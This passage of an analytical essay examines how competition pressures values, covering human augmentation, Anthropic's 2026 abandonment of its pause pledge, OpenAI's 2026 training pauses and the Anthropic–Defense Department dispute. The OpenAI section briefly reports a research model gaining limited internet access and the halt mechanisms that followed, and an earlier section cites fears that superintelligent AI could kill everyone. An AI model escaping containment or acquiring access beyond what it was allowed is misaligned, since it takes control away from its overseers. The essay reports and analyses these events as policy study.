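Augmentation could also help people keep their values. Hughes (2018), in *Human augmentation and the age of the transhuman*, expects drugs and devices to strengthen self-control, empathy and moral reasoning, and thinks electronic checklists that nudge people towards wiser choices will be safer than altering the brain directly. A bank officer with a better memory might recall how an earlier refusal went wrong, and one who tired less easily might listen carefully to the last call of the day.

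There is some evidence for this from medicine. Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and compared the same person's periods on and off medication. Crime rates during medicated periods were 32 per cent lower among men and 41 per cent lower among women. These were patients receiving treatment, so healthy people might benefit much less.

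Employers would pay for self-control that keeps staff at their desks, but they have less reason to pay for reflection that leads an officer to object to the bank's rules. Hughes himself expects the same tools to give governments, religious institutions and military commanders access to people's moral feelings. An army could use the tools to make soldiers more careful about civilians, or to make them feel less when they kill. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav raises the related concern that implants that made people more intelligent but not wiser would help reckless AI developers as much as careful ones.

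### Cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think augmented people could not keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers will build the car first. An implant that fed information into the brain would have to beat reading from a screen, which already works well. Even someone who could control ten computers by thought would be hopelessly outmatched by an AI that controlled a million. niplav also notes that if an implant doubles a person's speed, the advantage disappears once AI doubles its own speed. Yudkowsky and Soares still favour augmentation, because they think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and that smarter people might find a way to avoid this.

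If they are right about the pace, firms will replace people before implants can change them, and there is much less reason to worry about augmented workers. Some reason would remain, because people also compete in contests that exclude machines. Sprinters still dope, for example, even though motorcycles are faster, because they race only against other people. A law that reserved certain jobs for people would create more contests of this kind, and the applicants would have the same reasons as the two lawyers to take whatever gave them an advantage.

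## Whether promises, agreements and laws can protect values from competition

The two lawyers competing for a promotion could each promise not to take the stimulant. But if only one kept the promise, that lawyer would probably lose the promotion, so neither can rely on a promise that nobody checks or enforces. AI developers, who are hybrids themselves because people and AI now do their research together, have made promises of this kind. Several of those promises came under pressure in 2026.

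### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this promise. It kept the safeguards it already had, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, but turned the most demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

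From its second version, the policy included an exception to the pledge that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

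Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's announcement (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

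Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts design flaws first among the reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by hostile states once the models became capable enough, which might happen within two years. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. An honest finding by staff that a model had reached that level could therefore have halted the company's work. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

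Competition was still probably a necessary cause on this account, because a company without rivals could have taken the years. Karnofsky says a slowdown might be a good idea if the rest of the industry did the same, but he expects some companies to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic adapted to a race it foresaw, before any careless rival had overtaken it. This is much as Dafoe's idea of vicarious selection would predict, though Anthropic's forecast could be wrong.

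The change soon mattered. In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Karnofsky had written that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the corresponding threshold would require a unilateral pause or slowdown.

### What remains of the promise

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

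None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, where delay would have the worst consequences. The second commitment also depends on evidence about every serious competitor. If there were five, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about a third.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance, because they think an honest account of the constraints is better than a pledge the company would not keep. They also value Anthropic's new public risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without publishing similar reports. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments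 speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the same organisation published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning about it, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatures therefore show shared distrust of Anthropic more than agreement on a remedy.

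Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. The charge of racing is harder to answer. Amodei, the chief executive, argues that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian powers may get it instead. This is the collective action problem again, and any developer that thought itself more careful than its rivals could make the same argument.

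When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that a trust with a duty to the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that they could ally with the founders against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Even a secure trust would protect the board only from shareholders, and a rival could still take the company's customers.

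### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, although no agreement obliged its rivals to stop too. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

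Competition did not prevent these pauses, and OpenAI's models were still among the strongest in December. But the second pause lasted 11 days, whereas the pause Karnofsky feared might have lasted years. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, since it would have to answer for any damage done by a model that escaped its control. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad. OpenAI has shown that it can stop briefly after an obvious fault, but stopping for months over a danger that rivals doubted would be much harder.

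### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause.

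Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label that can stop defence contractors from using a supplier. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

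Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

This dispute began with pressure from a customer that also held the powers of a government, not with competition. But competition among suppliers weakened Anthropic's position, because the department could switch to another supplier, and Anthropic's managers could have told themselves, like the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, that refusing would achieve nothing.

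Anthropic's managers refused the two uses anyway, and the company could afford to lose the contract. It was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much. The managers still took a real risk, because the supply-chain label threatened far more business than the contract. But refusing two uses does not slow the development of the next model, whereas a long pause would have put the company behind its competitors. That difference may explain why Anthropic kept its commitment on uses and dropped its commitment to pause.

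### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi describes three conditions that could each in principle prevent competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. States or other groups could coordinate strongly enough to enforce such bans on one another. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals without losing what it had.

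A government can already hold the firms inside its borders to common rules. If it makes every bank hear the applicants it refuses, a bank no longer falls behind its domestic rivals by doing so. No authority has the same power over states. Assadi thinks one could arise by consent or by conquest, especially if AI made one country's economy grow much faster than the rest. It would also have to last, because a world government that broke up after a million years would have stopped the competition for only a small part of the time that Earth will support life.

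Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved to the next one each day, so everybody had a turn at the good spots. The fishers policed the scheme themselves. On a larger scale, states limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

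Agreements between states are harder to reach when neither side can trust the other to keep them. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so it takes 60 per cent of the disputed land without fighting. The land makes it stronger, and it may then demand more. One proposed remedy, designed for climate treaties, requires each party to deposit a large sum in advance, which it forfeits if it breaks the agreement.

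Better technology might help rivals check on one another, but it might also help them cheat. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared sound but was secretly designed to cheat. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Developers who agreed to limit their AI training would have similar trouble trusting the software that measured how much computing they used.

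Assadi's example of a strong defence is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. They kept their hunter-gatherer way of life partly because farmers couldn't compete with them for land until ships could reach the islands. Few hybrids are this isolated from their competitors.

The three conditions also give a rough way to estimate the danger. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a lasting world government is 20 per cent, the chance of strong coordination if there is no such government is 30 per cent, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 40 per cent. The chance that none of the three occurs is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate, but anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

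### How large a penalty must be

A law reduces what a firm gains by dropping a value only if the firm expects the authorities to enforce the law. Suppose a bank saves 2 per cent of its revenue by skipping hearings that the law requires, and regulators catch 5 per cent of such breaches. The bank's expected loss exceeds its saving only if the penalty is more than 40 per cent of revenue (0.02 ÷ 0.05).

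| Share of breaches that regulators catch | Penalty needed to cancel a saving of 2 per cent |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent of revenue |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 67 per cent | 3 per cent |

A weaker penalty only slows the decline of law-abiding banks. With a 5 per cent chance of getting caught and a fine of 20 per cent of revenue, the expected loss from breaking the law is 1 per cent of revenue, so the disadvantage of law-abiding banks falls from 2 per cent to 1. In the model of keepers and droppers, their share would take about 219 rounds to fall from 90 per cent to 50, rather than 109.

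Raising fines deters breaches only up to a point. If a fine of 10 per cent of revenue would bankrupt a bank, a fine of 40 per cent gives it little more to fear, and a bank already close to failure may risk either. Catching more breaches often works better. Regulators could send test applicants, or use AI to check recordings of the calls. Law-abiding rivals also have a reason to report a cheat that is undercutting them, so competition can help enforce a rule that applies to everyone.

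### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that judge a person's creditworthiness, though not a company's. Article 14 requires developers to design each of these systems so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

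The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards that firms needed were late. But the European Commission had also presented the delay as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive, so competition between economies put pressure on a law meant to protect a value from competition between firms.

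The Act does not generally require a person to review every decision, and it sets no minimum time for a review. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A lender could probably comply with a small team that watches for faults and can stop the system. This would protect applicants from some of the worst errors, but not every applicant would get to talk to an officer.

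A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. By the calculation above, a 3 per cent fine would cancel a 2 per cent saving only if regulators caught at least two-thirds of breaches. The actual deterrent may be stronger, because regulators can also take a system off the market and oversight may cost much less than 2 per cent of revenue.

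### The dangers of restricting competition

Any authority strong enough to stop competition could also protect itself from competitors. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no free country nearby where they could see a better way of life. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even help them keep power.

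Milder restrictions have the same faults to a lesser degree. Carlsmith compares them with guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and grow worse at their work. Rules made in the name of a value can instead protect a privileged group, as the old rules of the New York exchange did when specialists cheated the customers they were supposed to serve. A large bank might support compulsory hearings mainly because small competitors could not afford them. *The MisAnthropic Statement* similarly accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

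Rules that protect values from competition can also preserve the wrong values. The Tokugawa shoguns preserved the rank of the samurai by limiting competition. Most people now would reject many values that past rulers would have made permanent, and people in the future may reject many of ours. Competition between societies gives those with mistaken values a reason to learn, and gives their members other societies to move to.

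AI could make such mistakes much harder to undo. Human rulers die, and their successors often disagree with them. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could keep a detailed record of someone's values indefinitely, enforce those values, and return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted. He would say humanity had chosen its future if "some group of humans" had decided what goals to give these systems. That group could be very small, and everyone else might prefer the future that competition would have brought.

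Trying to prevent erosion might also achieve little. If competition shapes history as strongly as the argument for erosion suggests, people should doubt their power to redirect it. Carlsmith adds that selection happens at many levels, including inside any body that restricts competition. In a world government, for example, officials who are good at gaining power could replace those who care about its purpose.

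### Facing both dangers

Carlsmith accepts most of these objections but does not conclude that people should leave competition unrestricted. He thinks the best futures would probably require substantial restriction, at least on power-maximisers, which no agreement would restrain. He finds the means frightening, as they might include bans on creating certain kinds of minds, or limits on reproduction, technology and military power. He compares such measures to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

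Carlsmith proposes weighing both dangers together and judging each restriction by what it would probably become, not by its best version. Unrestricted competition might strip away most of what people care about, and a badly designed restriction could be worse. He does not claim to know where the balance lies. He also doubts that the right long-term path is to restrict competition so heavily that human labour stays important to the economy.

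The danger of a restriction depends greatly on how much it covers. When an audience member proposed banning only power-maximisers and allowing all other values, Carlsmith replied that the problem would become easier if the range of dangerous values proved that narrow. A rule requiring lenders to give refused applicants a hearing is narrower still. One country can try it while its neighbours do not, compare what happens to borrowers, and repeal it if the hearings prove a formality. A permanent world authority would not allow such a comparison. But for military AI or the race to build more capable models, a rule in one country may do little, because the most important rivals are in other countries.
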